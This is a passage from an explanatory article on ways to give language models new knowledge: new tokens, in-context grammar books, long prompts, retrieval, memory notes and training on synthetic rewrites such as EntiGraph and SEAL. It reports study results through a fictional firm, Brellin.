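Kim and colleagues compare their test with several others. NEO-BENCH covers 2,505 new English words, SLANG tests whether models can infer the meanings of 408 recent Urban Dictionary entries, and CNeo-Bench, from 2026, has 4,759 Chinese items. None of the three gives separate scores for words that appeared before and after each model's training cutoff, which makes it harder to tell whether a model remembered a meaning or inferred it.

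### Giving a word its own token

A model that learns "glimp" from its context window needs the definition or an example again in every new conversation. To add the word permanently, a developer can give it its own token in three steps:

1. Add "glimp" to the list of tokens and a new row to the table of embeddings.
2. Fill the row with a starting value, such as a copy of the embedding for an existing word.
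3. Train the model on text that contains "glimp", but let training change only the new row.

If e is the new embedding and θ stands for all the existing weights, training looks for

the e that minimises the average loss(text; θ, e), with θ fixed.

For a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, training adjusts just 4,096 numbers. The rank-16 adapter for a single matrix in the earlier example had 131,072, or 32 times as many.

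The existing weights stay the same, so the new embedding has to produce useful results from calculations the model can already perform. That seems feasible for "glimp", since the model has the concepts of electric power, a drop and a short time. The embedding has to activate the right combination of them when the layers process it.

#### Why the rest of the model stays the same

A model looks up only the embeddings of the tokens in the text it is processing. If the text doesn't contain "glimp", the model never uses the new embedding row, and all its other weights are unchanged, so its output probabilities are exactly the same as before. An adapter, however, can change the output probabilities for any text, because every input passes through it.

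The guarantee depends on two details. First, the software that splits the text must match only whole words. If it replaced the letters "glimp" wherever they occurred, it would also change how the model reads "glimpse".

The second is whether the model can write the new token. If it can, the token takes some probability away from the others at every position:

p′(v) = p(v) × (1 − p′(glimp))

Here p(v) is the old probability of an existing token v, and the primes mark the probabilities after the addition. If the model gives "glimp" a probability of 0.001 at some position, every other token's probability there shrinks by 0.1%. A developer can avoid this by letting the model read the new token but never write it. The model could still spell the word out in fragments, but the training would not have taught it when to.

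#### What neologism learning achieved

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used this approach with Google's Gemma-3 4B and prevented the model from writing the new tokens. They wanted to control the model's answers, so each new word stood for a property such as brevity or flattery. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request for a particular kind of answer, with the new token in place of an adjective. For each property, they used 700 questions with three answers each, or 2,100 examples, and the new token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate".

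Each example paired an answer that had the property with one of the model's normal answers. The loss fell when the embedding made the first answer more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to the second. This loss generally worked better than the ordinary next-token loss.

Hewitt and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap that the new word closed between the model's normal behavior and the training answers:

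share = (score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

For example, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98% of this gap, so answers averaged about two sentences. The average across seven properties was 92%. Six reached at least 95%, but a word for long answers closed only 36% of the gap.

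When Hewitt and colleagues instead put ten examples in the context window, Gemma did far worse than with the trained embedding. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with the examples alone, so the advantage of a new token may be smaller for a more capable model.

The model could often describe the meaning it had learned for a new word, although the training examples contained no descriptions. To check these descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues put them in the prompt in place of the new word. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%. Some synonyms changed the model's answers even though they made little sense to people. For the "single sentence" word, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from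 a median of 37 sentences to 4.

These words described properties of the model's own answers, so the results don't show that an embedding can learn the meaning of "glimp" equally well. The Brellin notice also contains only one definition, not 2,100 examples, so a developer would have to collect or generate sentences that use the word, including some that distinguish a glimp from a blackout.

The method works less well for "feed the heron". A developer could turn the whole phrase into one token, but "fed the heron" and "feeding the heron" would need their own tokens, or software that recognised them as forms of the same phrase. The new token would also appear in the wildlife park's messages, so its embedding would have to support both meanings, and how the model processes ordinary sentences about herons could change.

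### A language from one grammar book

*Machine Translation from One Book*, by Tanzer and colleagues, is a much larger test of learning from a text. The model has to translate a language it barely saw in training, Kalamang, which is spoken in Indonesian Papua and has almost no written texts. The model receives a grammar book written for linguists, a word list and a few hundred sentence pairs in its context window, then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English.

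The usual score for translation is chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A related score, chrF++, also counts words and pairs of words, so it partly accounts for word order. A good translation can score low on both if it uses different words from the reference.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model in the original study of learning Kalamang from a grammar book scored 45.8 chrF when translating from English, compared with 57.0 for a linguist who worked from the same materials. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, scored 59.1. Models seemed able to learn a language from a grammar book about as well as a trained person.

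#### Grammar or example sentences

A grammar book contains many example sentences with translations, and a model might learn from those and ignore the explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested this by separating the two. The examples and word pairs made up less than a fifth of the text. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash either part or the whole book and measured chrF++:

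| Material in the context window | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The book's explanations did not improve the model's score when it translated Kalamang into English. They seemed to add 3.6 points when it translated English into Kalamang, but most of this gain disappeared when Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and kept the book's word-by-word analyses of them. With those examples alone, the model scored 33.7. Scores also closely followed the proportion of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, which suggests that the explanations helped mainly because they mentioned more Kalamang words.

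In the same study, a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang after an hour of fine-tuning on the examples. This nearly matched Gemini's score when given the whole book, but the small model did worse translating into English, scoring 28.6.

A summary of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, drawn from a database and combined with the book's examples, helped Gemini slightly in recognising scrambled sentences and labelling the parts of words. For translation, however, the evidence favoured examples over explanations.

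Shaw and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, and got a similar result. The model scored 17.4 chrF on Kalamang with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with the sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The 1.5-point gain from adding the grammar to the sentence pairs is well within the margin of error.

The researchers then tested the model on Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers, mostly in and around northeast Nigeria, and asked native speakers to judge the results. The model received a dictionary and either a 373-page grammar or just the grammar's 2,001 example sentences. On everyday sentences of realistic length, it scored only 17.7 chrF with the grammar and 19.2 with the examples. A linguist who used the grammar and dictionary scored 19.3.

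The judges compared each translation with a native speaker's, on a scale where 100% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. On these sentences, the model scored 9% for fluency with the grammar and 15% with the examples, and the linguist scored 12%. The high scores for Kalamang are therefore probably partly due to short, easy test sentences. The linguist's result also suggests that the Kanuri grammar and dictionary did not contain enough information for natural translations.

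For "glimp", these results favour storing several example sentences as well as the definition. The comparison is loose because translating a language requires thousands of words, and the definition of "glimp" is much simpler than a chapter on verb endings.

#### Results from 2026

Newer work suggests that grammar can help when someone has already worked out how it applies to the sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models translate from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant grammar rules and dictionary entries. The other used the same information in a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in. The analysis improved most scores, by as much as 11.9 chrF points for one Gemma 4 model on Chintang.

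The analyses relied on existing grammatical annotations of each sentence, which a reader of new text would not have. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write the analyses themselves, the models learned the format but made many mistakes, and translation improved less. Models also have difficulty applying rules in languages with no irregularities. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) used pairs of invented formal languages and found that accuracy falls as the grammar and the sentences get longer.

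Models can get better at using reference material, however. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages for a range of languages. The models produced several translations of each sentence, and training made the ones with higher chrF scores more likely. None of the training sentences were in Kalamang, yet a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for translating English into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6.

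Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations, with the same prompts, brought the Qwen model to only 28.6 on Kalamang. Across five unfamiliar languages, the model's average score was 18 before training, 27 after reinforcement learning and 9 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on the Romansh varieties in the training data and on two closely related ones. It seems to have taught the model those languages but weakened its ability to use a reference book for others.

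Training a model's weights on grammar-book material has had mixed results. The factorial study that produced "weeder" generated artificial sentences from grammar books and fine-tuned models on them in 32 ways per language. For Kalamang, 75% of these versions beat the fine-tuning baseline, and the best gained 8.8 chrF++ points. For Mandan, a Native American language, 84% did worse than the baseline.

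## Keeping new material outside the weights

A system can also keep the Brellin notice as text, without changing the model's weights. The simplest way is to put the notice into the prompt of every conversation. If there is too much text for that, the system can store it and retrieve the relevant passages when a question arrives, or write short notes of its own and revise them as it reads more. Each method depends on getting the right text into the model's context window and on the model using it well.

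### Putting everything in the prompt

Suppose Brellin's office adds the notice to the instructions that open every conversation with its assistant. The model then receives the notice with every question, so no search is needed to find it. The notice takes up fewer than a hundred tokens, and when the firm changes its head again, someone edits one line.

Putting new text in the prompt works less well as the text grows. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT 5.6 Sol's context window at 1.05 million tokens, more than the whole of *War and Peace*. But attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so each token of an answer takes more computation after a long prompt. On rented H100 chips, serving a 256,000-token window instead of a 16,000-token one multiplied the cost per generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, by 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and by 7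 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Users seldom notice because providers tend to charge a fixed price per token.

Accuracy also falls as prompts get longer, by an amount that depends on the task. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The leading commercial models were close to perfect at finding a fact stated in the prompt. They were much worse at state tracking, such as working out which cup hides a ball after a long series of swaps, and at pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from many earlier games. Among all the models tested, scores on these two abilities fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even the leading models often did no better than a simple guessing strategy at tracking cups, piles of coins and market orders. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, which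 would have made the puzzles much easier.

A model should therefore find the Brellin notice in a long prompt, but it could easily fail to work out who heads each department from a log of 2,000 appointments, transfers and resignations.

Accuracy also depends on where the text appears in the prompt. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares three models on prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and finds the lowest accuracy when the supporting sentence is near the middle. Some models fail abruptly with very long prompts. In *ATLAS* (2026), which covers 26 models, one group lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, while GLM-4.7's score dropped from 30.1 to 7.0 between 128,000 and 256,000.

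For documents that fit comfortably in the context window, though, giving the model the full text is hard to beat. *CL-bench* (2026) consists of tasks that depend on new material written by experts. When the researchers removed this material from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them, so what it had learned in training was almost no help. The material averages about 10,400 tokens per task, and *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve more elaborate methods gained little over supplying it in full.

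### How retrieval ranks passages

A store can hold far more text than a prompt. The usual kind of search works as follows:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages.
2. An encoder, a language model adapted for search, turns each passage into a single embedding. This list of numbers represents the whole passage instead of one token.
3. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length.
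4. Software multiplies the question's numbers by each passage's, position by position, and adds up the products. The passages with the highest totals go into the context window.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question "Who runs Brellin?" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Stored passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
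| The new Brellin notice | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| An old article that names Paul Reiss as head | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 + 0 + 0 = 0.80 |
| A wildlife park's leaflet on herons | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

The notice ranks first, but the old article ranks second because the score reflects what a passage is about, not its date. If the software passes the top two passages to the model, the model receives both names and needs the dates to choose between them.

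Keyword search is an older alternative. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works very well for "What is a glimp?" because hardly any other passage contains "glimp". Many systems fetch more passages than they need, then improve their order with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each passage.

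### Questions that do not resemble the passage

A new employee might ask, "Why does my manager keep postponing the supplier decision, and what do people here call that?" The notice answers the second half, but it shares few words with the question besides "manager" and "decision." It shares even fewer with a question about why the pumps restarted overnight, although the engineer asking may need the definition of "glimp" to read the fault log.

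BRIGHT, a collection of search tests, contains many questions that share few keywords with the passages that help answer them. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, used it and two other collections, 20 datasets in all, to find out where such searches go wrong. They kept the passage embeddings fixed and calculated, for each question, an embedding that would rank the right passages as high as possible. The search found at least 95% of the right passages on nearly every dataset with these ideal question embeddings, but rarely more than 50%, and often less than 25%, with the embeddings that encoders produced.

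The ideal embeddings depend on knowing the right passages in advance, so a real system shouldn't be expected to match them, but they show that the stored passages are usually not the obstacle. Training the encoder on example questions helped little with new ones. On BRIGHT, a fine-tuned encoder with 4 billion weights found 98% of the right passages for its training questions and 24.5% for questions it hadn't trained on.

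### The limit on a single embedding

There is also a mathematical limit on what one embedding per passage can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of n passages and asked that every possible set of k passages be the top result for some question. Each embedding has d numbers and length 1, and the k right passages must outscore all the others by at least 2γ, where γ is a safety margin. Then

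d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n.

The proof is a packing argument. If two questions have different sets of right passages, some passage i belongs only to the first set and some passage j only to the second. Passage i must score 2γ above j for the first question and 2γ below j for the second, so the two question embeddings are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Since volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the smaller balls can fit, and C(n, k) cannot exceed that number.

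With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, the bound requires 12 numbers per embedding for all pairs, 425 for all sets of 100, and 3,296 for all sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and those used in web search often have fewer than 1,000. The bound isn't a problem for a user who wants the Brellin notice, but it could matter for requests with many right answers, such as a list of every supplier that has changed its head, if users may ask for any combination.

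Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that embeddings with dimension proportional to k log(n/k) are enough to achieve the best possible margin. For small k, going from a million passages to a trillion only about doubles the required dimension. Real collections also need far fewer combinations than the theorem allows for.

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to show the problem in ordinary language. It contains 50,000 short profiles of people and questions such as who likes a certain food, and each question has two right answers. Embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms in a 46-profile version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 embedding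 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with all 46 original profiles in its prompt.

Wikum and colleagues' results suggest that the question encoder causes most of these failures. The theorem does not explain them, since embeddings of only 12 numbers can solve the 46-profile version. One remedy is to store several embeddings per passage, typically one per token, and match them with those of the question. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, such a model found 99.8% of the right profiles for new LIMIT questions after fine-tuning, compared with 6.8% for the single-embedding Qwen3 model. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some collections a single embedding would need to be exponentially large, while a set of embeddings of moderate total size is enough.

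### Joining facts from several documents

Suppose a user asks where the head of Brellin went to university. The notice names Okoye as the head, and a conference programme lists Okoye's university but doesn't mention Brellin. A search using the user's question is likely to find the notice and miss the programme.

*PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding search with a reranker, using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions and scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The method scored about 60 on two sets of mostly single-fact questions, 43.7 on MuSiQue, which requires linking several facts, and 11.8 on LV-Eval, a harder set with a larger document store. It scored 68.2 on HotpotQA, which also requires linking facts but is easier to answer from memory. With no documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.0 on HotpotQA and 22.0 on MuSiQue.

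Panini restructures each document as soon as it arrives. A language model turns the text into a network of people, things and events, joined by short questions and answers. For the Brellin notice, these might include:

- Who replaced Paul Reiss as head of Brellin? Ines Okoye.
- Whom did Ines Okoye replace? Paul Reiss.
- What do Brellin's engineers call a brief power dip? A glimp.

Storing a fact in both directions lets a search find it from either its subject or its object, which avoids the reversal failures that fine-tuned models have.

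A model first splits the university question into two simpler ones, "Who is the head of Brellin?" and "Where did that person study?" Panini then looks for answers to the first, using keyword search over the names and embedding search over the stored questions. A reranker scores the candidates, and Panini inserts each plausible answer into the second question. It keeps up to five of the resulting chains of answers and ranks them by the geometric mean of their scores. If the chain through Okoye scores 0.9 at both steps, its overall score is √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.90. A chain through Reiss, based on the old article, might score 0.8 and 0.9, for an overall score of 0.85.

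Panini connects names within a document when it stores the document, but makes connections between documents only when someone asks a question. The old article's answer, "Paul Reiss", therefore stays in the store, and the answering model may receive both chains.

Panini averaged 56.1 across six question sets, compared with 53.3 for HippoRAG 2, the next-best method, and 50.5 for embedding search with a reranker. It also gave the answering model only about 320 tokens per question, less than half as many as ordinary retrieval. It scored 52.3 on MuSiQue but only 14.8 on LV-Eval, a harder set that remains largely unsolved.

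Rajesh and colleagues also tested questions that the stored documents could not answer. Panini declined about 73% of them, HippoRAG 2 declined 58.5%, and plain keyword search declined 79.1% but did badly on the answerable ones. However, Panini requires extra work for every document, even those nobody asks about, and smaller models sometimes leave facts out of the network.

### Notes that the system revises

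A system can also revise its earlier notes based on what it reads. If its file says Reiss is the head of Brellin, the model could replace that line with "Head of Brellin: Ines Okoye since March, previously Paul Reiss" and add the two expressions. At the start of the next session, software loads the file into the context window, or searches the file if it has grown too long. ChatGPT and Claude both have memory features that carry saved information from one conversation to another.

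The main danger is that a revision drops something. If the new line leaves out Reiss, the system can no longer tell who was in charge in February. Belcak and colleagues give the more extreme example of an agent that records coin tosses. Even a good summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of the results, and a summary of that summary loses more. They propose also saving the complete record outside the prompt and letting the model search it.

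For many tasks, replacing a long conversation with a summary seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol work on long jobs such as repairing software. Whenever the conversation reached a set length, often 12,000 to 36,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and continued in a fresh conversation with only the task and the summary. The change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 points, and each model lost more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 settings.

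The experiments also replaced long documents in the prompt with files that the models could search and read in part. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the full-prompt score or rose, in one case by 40 points, though some of that gain may come from the search tools. The experiments tested whether a model could finish a job, but not whether its notes would still be useful months later for an unforeseen question.

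### Is external memory enough?

If notes and searches work this well, it is natural to ask why anyone should change the weights. The argument against doing so can be set out in four premises:

1. What counts is what the whole system can do, wherever the knowledge is.
2. A capable model can use new text in its context window at least as well as it can use the same text after training on it.
3. Each task needs only a small part of what is stored, and the system can find that part.
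4. People can inspect, correct and delete stored text much more easily than knowledge in weights.

If all four hold, a weight update adds risk and little else.

The first premise is mostly a choice of definition. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, makes a similar choice when it counts the software around a model as one of the places where the model's abilities can grow. The fourth premise is hard to dispute. As Rajesh and colleagues point out, weights provide no built-in way to identify where a fact came from or to remove it.

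The second is well supported for facts and their direct consequences, as the experiments by Lampinen, Park and their colleagues showed. It is weaker when the lesson is spread over many examples. Most models in *LEAPS* got worse once the prompt became long, even though more examples should in principle make a pattern easier to learn.

Belcak and colleagues found that the amount of text models chose to read stayed roughly the same as documents grew longer, which is evidence for the third premise. The BRIGHT results are evidence against the other half of that premise, since searches often miss text that would help.

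#### The cost of every use

Training on a text costs money once, but a stored text costs money each time the model reads it. This cost is trivial for the Brellin notice, but a list of 1,000 of the firm's own expressions, with 30 tokens of explanation for each, would add 30,000 tokens to every conversation. Retrieval reduces this by supplying only the few relevant explanations, and the total can be small, as with Panini's 320 tokens per question. The objection about cost is therefore strongest for material that nearly every task needs, which is also where Rajesh and colleagues see a role for training. They consider the two kinds of memory complementary and suggest using the external store to identify what is worth moving into the weights.

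#### Shallow integration

Stored text affects an answer only if something prompts the system to retrieve it. A message that contains "glimp" will trigger the right search, but a request to draft a report in the style of Brellin's engineers may not. Without that search, the model cannot use "glimp", because the word is in neither its weights nor its context window. Training the model on the text does not reliably solve this, since models often fail to combine or apply facts they have been trained on.

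#### Skills that nobody can write down

Some things are hard to put into notes. Wang and colleagues consider retrieval unsuitable for user preferences and new languages. This seems too strict for preferences, because a note such as "keep answers short" works well enough. Their view is more convincing for languages, since the Kanuri translations fell far short even with a full grammar and dictionary in the prompt. A note can define "feed the heron", but one that made a model sound like a native speaker of Kanuri would be much harder to write.

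### Which changes require training

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests part of this dispute by comparing eight methods over four kinds of change. Most of the methods are tested on the same Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. Two of them leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a playbook of advice line by line. The others include reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which trains the model on new data while keeping its output close to that of its previous version.

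| Kind of change | Test | What worked best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fields | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation, the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | Reinforcement learning, which gained on changed facts without harming others | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
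| Gradual trends | Predicting share prices from annual reports, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation, which rose to about 62% on later years | GEPA, ACE and reinforcement learning got worse on later years |
| Results of the system's own actions | Chains of linked steps in an email program | ACE and fine-tuning, the only two methods tested | Success was close to zero on chains of ten steps |

In the email test, ACE's written advice raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. The two methods were used on different models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

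Some of the other results are fragile. The share-price test had only 50 reports per year, so chance could explain much of the difference between 62% and the 50% expected from guessing. In the Wikipedia test, many of the recorded changes were only formatting edits. On a cleaned version, self-distillation no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it did not teach it the changed ones. Reinforcement learning reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, up from 0.17 before any training.

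The study concludes that prompt-writing methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change, but it did not test retrieval. GEPA had to fit what it learned into a single set of instructions, and its scoring never included unchanged facts, so errors on those facts did not lower its score. A searchable store could keep each changed fact as a separate dated record without altering the rest. The case for training is stronger for new fields and gradual trends, where the system has to learn how to do something and there may be no single passage to look up.

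## Training on rewritten versions of a text

Continuing to pretrain a model on a new text as it stands teaches it very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on single passages from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions, and then asked the questions without showing the passage. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 33.5%. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 265 longer texts at once, and it then answered questions about them worse than before.

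Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A small collection is much narrower than the text a model was first trained on, so training on it repeatedly can damage the model's general command of English. The collection also states each fact in only one or two ways, which limited learning in the biography experiments too. Allen-Zhu and Li used templates to produce varied restatements, but for an ordinary text, a language model can write them.

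### Study material for the Brellin notice

With the notice in its context window, a model could write material like this:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restatements | Brellin has had a new head, Ines Okoye, since March. |
| | Until March, the head of Brellin was Paul Reiss. |
| | When the power drops for a moment, Brellin's engineers call it a glimp. |
| Questions and answers | Who runs Brellin? Ines Okoye, who took over from Paul Reiss in March. |
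| | What does "two glimps last night" mean? The power dipped briefly twice. |
| | Who at Brellin feeds the heron? A manager who keeps putting off a decision. |
| Implications | A letter to the head of Brellin should now go to Ines Okoye. |
| | A six-hour blackout is not a glimp. |
| | A manager who has fed the heron since June still has a decision to make. |

Several of these lines put "Brellin" before "Okoye", so the model also trains on the order that the notice lacks. The implications cover uses of the facts that a paraphrase would not mention.

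The model can also make things up. The notice gives no reason for the change, so "Paul Reiss retired in March" would be an invention, even though it looks like an implication. Training would put it into the weights along with the true statements, and the developer could not easily find it there later.

### EntiGraph

A model that rewrites the same text a hundred times soon starts to repeat itself. EntiGraph, the method of Yang and colleagues, forces more variety by changing what each new text has to be about:

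1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For each pair of entities, and for some sets of three, the model writes a new text about how they relate in the document.
3. The developer continues pretraining on all the new texts.

The Brellin notice has about six entities: Ines Okoye, Paul Reiss, Brellin, brief power dips, "glimp" and "feed the heron". They form 15 pairs and 20 sets of three. For the pair Okoye and "glimp", the model might write that Okoye runs a firm whose engineers call a brief power dip a glimp. That sentence connects two facts that the notice gives in separate sentences.

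Yang and colleagues tested the method on QuALITY, a set of articles and short books with multiple-choice questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the 265 texts from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result. To limit forgetting, they used replay, which mixes old data into the new. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the work, reports that each training batch had a 10% chance of coming from a general collection of text instead.

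Training on the synthetic text raised the model's accuracy on 4,609 four-option questions from 39.49% to 56.22% when it answered without access to the source texts. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage points. Plain rephrasing improved accuracy much more slowly, and Yang and colleagues stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

At least some of the gain must have come from the texts themselves, not from knowledge GPT-4 already had and passed on. Without the texts, GPT-4 answered only 51.30% of the questions correctly, less than the much smaller Llama model did after training.

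Retrieval still did better. The original Llama model reached 60.35% with a good search system, so training provided about 80% of retrieval's improvement. Using both raised accuracy to 62.60%.

#### Why rearranging facts helps

A model can learn more from rewritten versions of a text even though they contain no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which training only memorises links between entities. If a source links Okoye to Brellin and Brellin to "glimp", a model trained on it learns those two links but not the one between Okoye and "glimp".

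Each synthetic text starts from a random pair of entities. If a chain of links in the source connects them, the text states the missing link, along with links to the entities along the way. Suppose one text has probability a of supplying a particular missing link. The probability that the link is still missing after t texts is (1 − a)^t. For all links together,

share of links known ≈ p + C × (1 − average of (1 − a)^t).

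Here p is the share that the source states directly, and C is the additional share that can be derived by chaining stated links together. The average is over links with different values of a. Links with a high a appear early and the rest take much longer, so progress slows. A curve of this form closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens.

The formula also implies a ceiling at p + C. For example, a model can't learn why Reiss left by rewriting the Brellin notice, however many times it does so.

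### Combining documents and questions

More recent work shows how much the form of the synthetic text matters. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on QuALITY with up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Plain rephrasing, EntiGraph and Active Reading produced documents, while the fourth method produced questions and answers. In Active Reading, a model first proposes ways to study a text and then rewrites the text accordingly. Performance with all four methods levelled off below that of retrieval, even when a model with 70 billion weights wrote the training text for one with 8 billion.

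With an equal mixture of questions and Active Reading documents, performance did not level off and reached 67.0%, compared with about 65.3% for retrieval. Focusing each document on a particular question made the documents more varied and increased the relative lead over retrieval from 2.6% to 4.4%.

Han and colleagues think that documents mainly supply facts, while questions also teach a model how to recall them. To test this, they trained a model on QuALITY documents combined with questions about unrelated medical records. It did better than with QuALITY documents alone, though not as well as with questions about the QuALITY texts. Training on answers without a short explanation gave poor accuracy.

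The mixture beat retrieval in every combination of model and question set but one of the six, Qwen3 8B on a set of financial reports. When Han and colleagues combined the trained models with retrieval, accuracy was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than with retrieval alone.

Larger models needed less synthetic text to match retrieval. Based on curves fitted to the results, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as much synthetic text as source text, while one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. At the lower ratio, a 50-token notice would require only about 5,000 tokens of synthetic text, but a ratio measured on long stories may not apply to something so short.

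### SEAL

In these methods, people decide what kind of study material the model writes. SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues developed at MIT, instead rewards a model for writing material that improves its later answers. An inner loop tests one piece of this material, called a self-edit, and an outer loop uses the results to train the model to write better ones.

For a passage C with a set of questions τ, the inner loop works as follows:

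1. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit, SE. In the main experiments this is a list of implications, a format that comes from an earlier method called deductive closure training.
2. Software trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the self-edit, which turns the weights θ into θ′.
3. The updated model answers the questions without seeing the passage, and another model grades the answers.

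The outer loop converts the grade into a reward, r, and adjusts the original model to write self-edits that earn higher rewards. Its objective is to minimise

L(θ) = −E₍C,τ₎ [ E_SE [ r(SE, τ, θ) ] ].

The inner average, E_SE, is over the self-edits that the model with weights θ would write for a passage. The outer average is over passages and their questions. Minimising L maximises the average reward because of the minus sign.

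Zweiger and colleagues could not compute a gradient through the whole process of training and grading an updated model, and standard reinforcement learning methods were unstable, so they used a simpler procedure. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The best of each five received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce the best self-edits when given those passages, and ran this procedure twice.

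In the Brellin case, one self-edit might repeat the notice in slightly different words, while another might list facts such as "The head of Brellin is Ines Okoye" and "Paul Reiss no longer runs Brellin". If the model answers more questions correctly after training on the list, the outer loop makes the model more likely to write such lists for other passages. SEAL then discards the adapters and keeps only the improved ability to write self-edits.

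#### Results

The first version of the study reported these percentages of correct answers without access to the text:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

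When the model learned from a single passage, the outer loop raised accuracy by 7.3 points over training on implications the model wrote before the outer loop had trained it. Some of this gain may be due to length, since the self-edits became more detailed over the rounds. But when Zweiger and colleagues asked the model for longer self-edits, accuracy rose, and the outer loop then improved it further by a similar margin.

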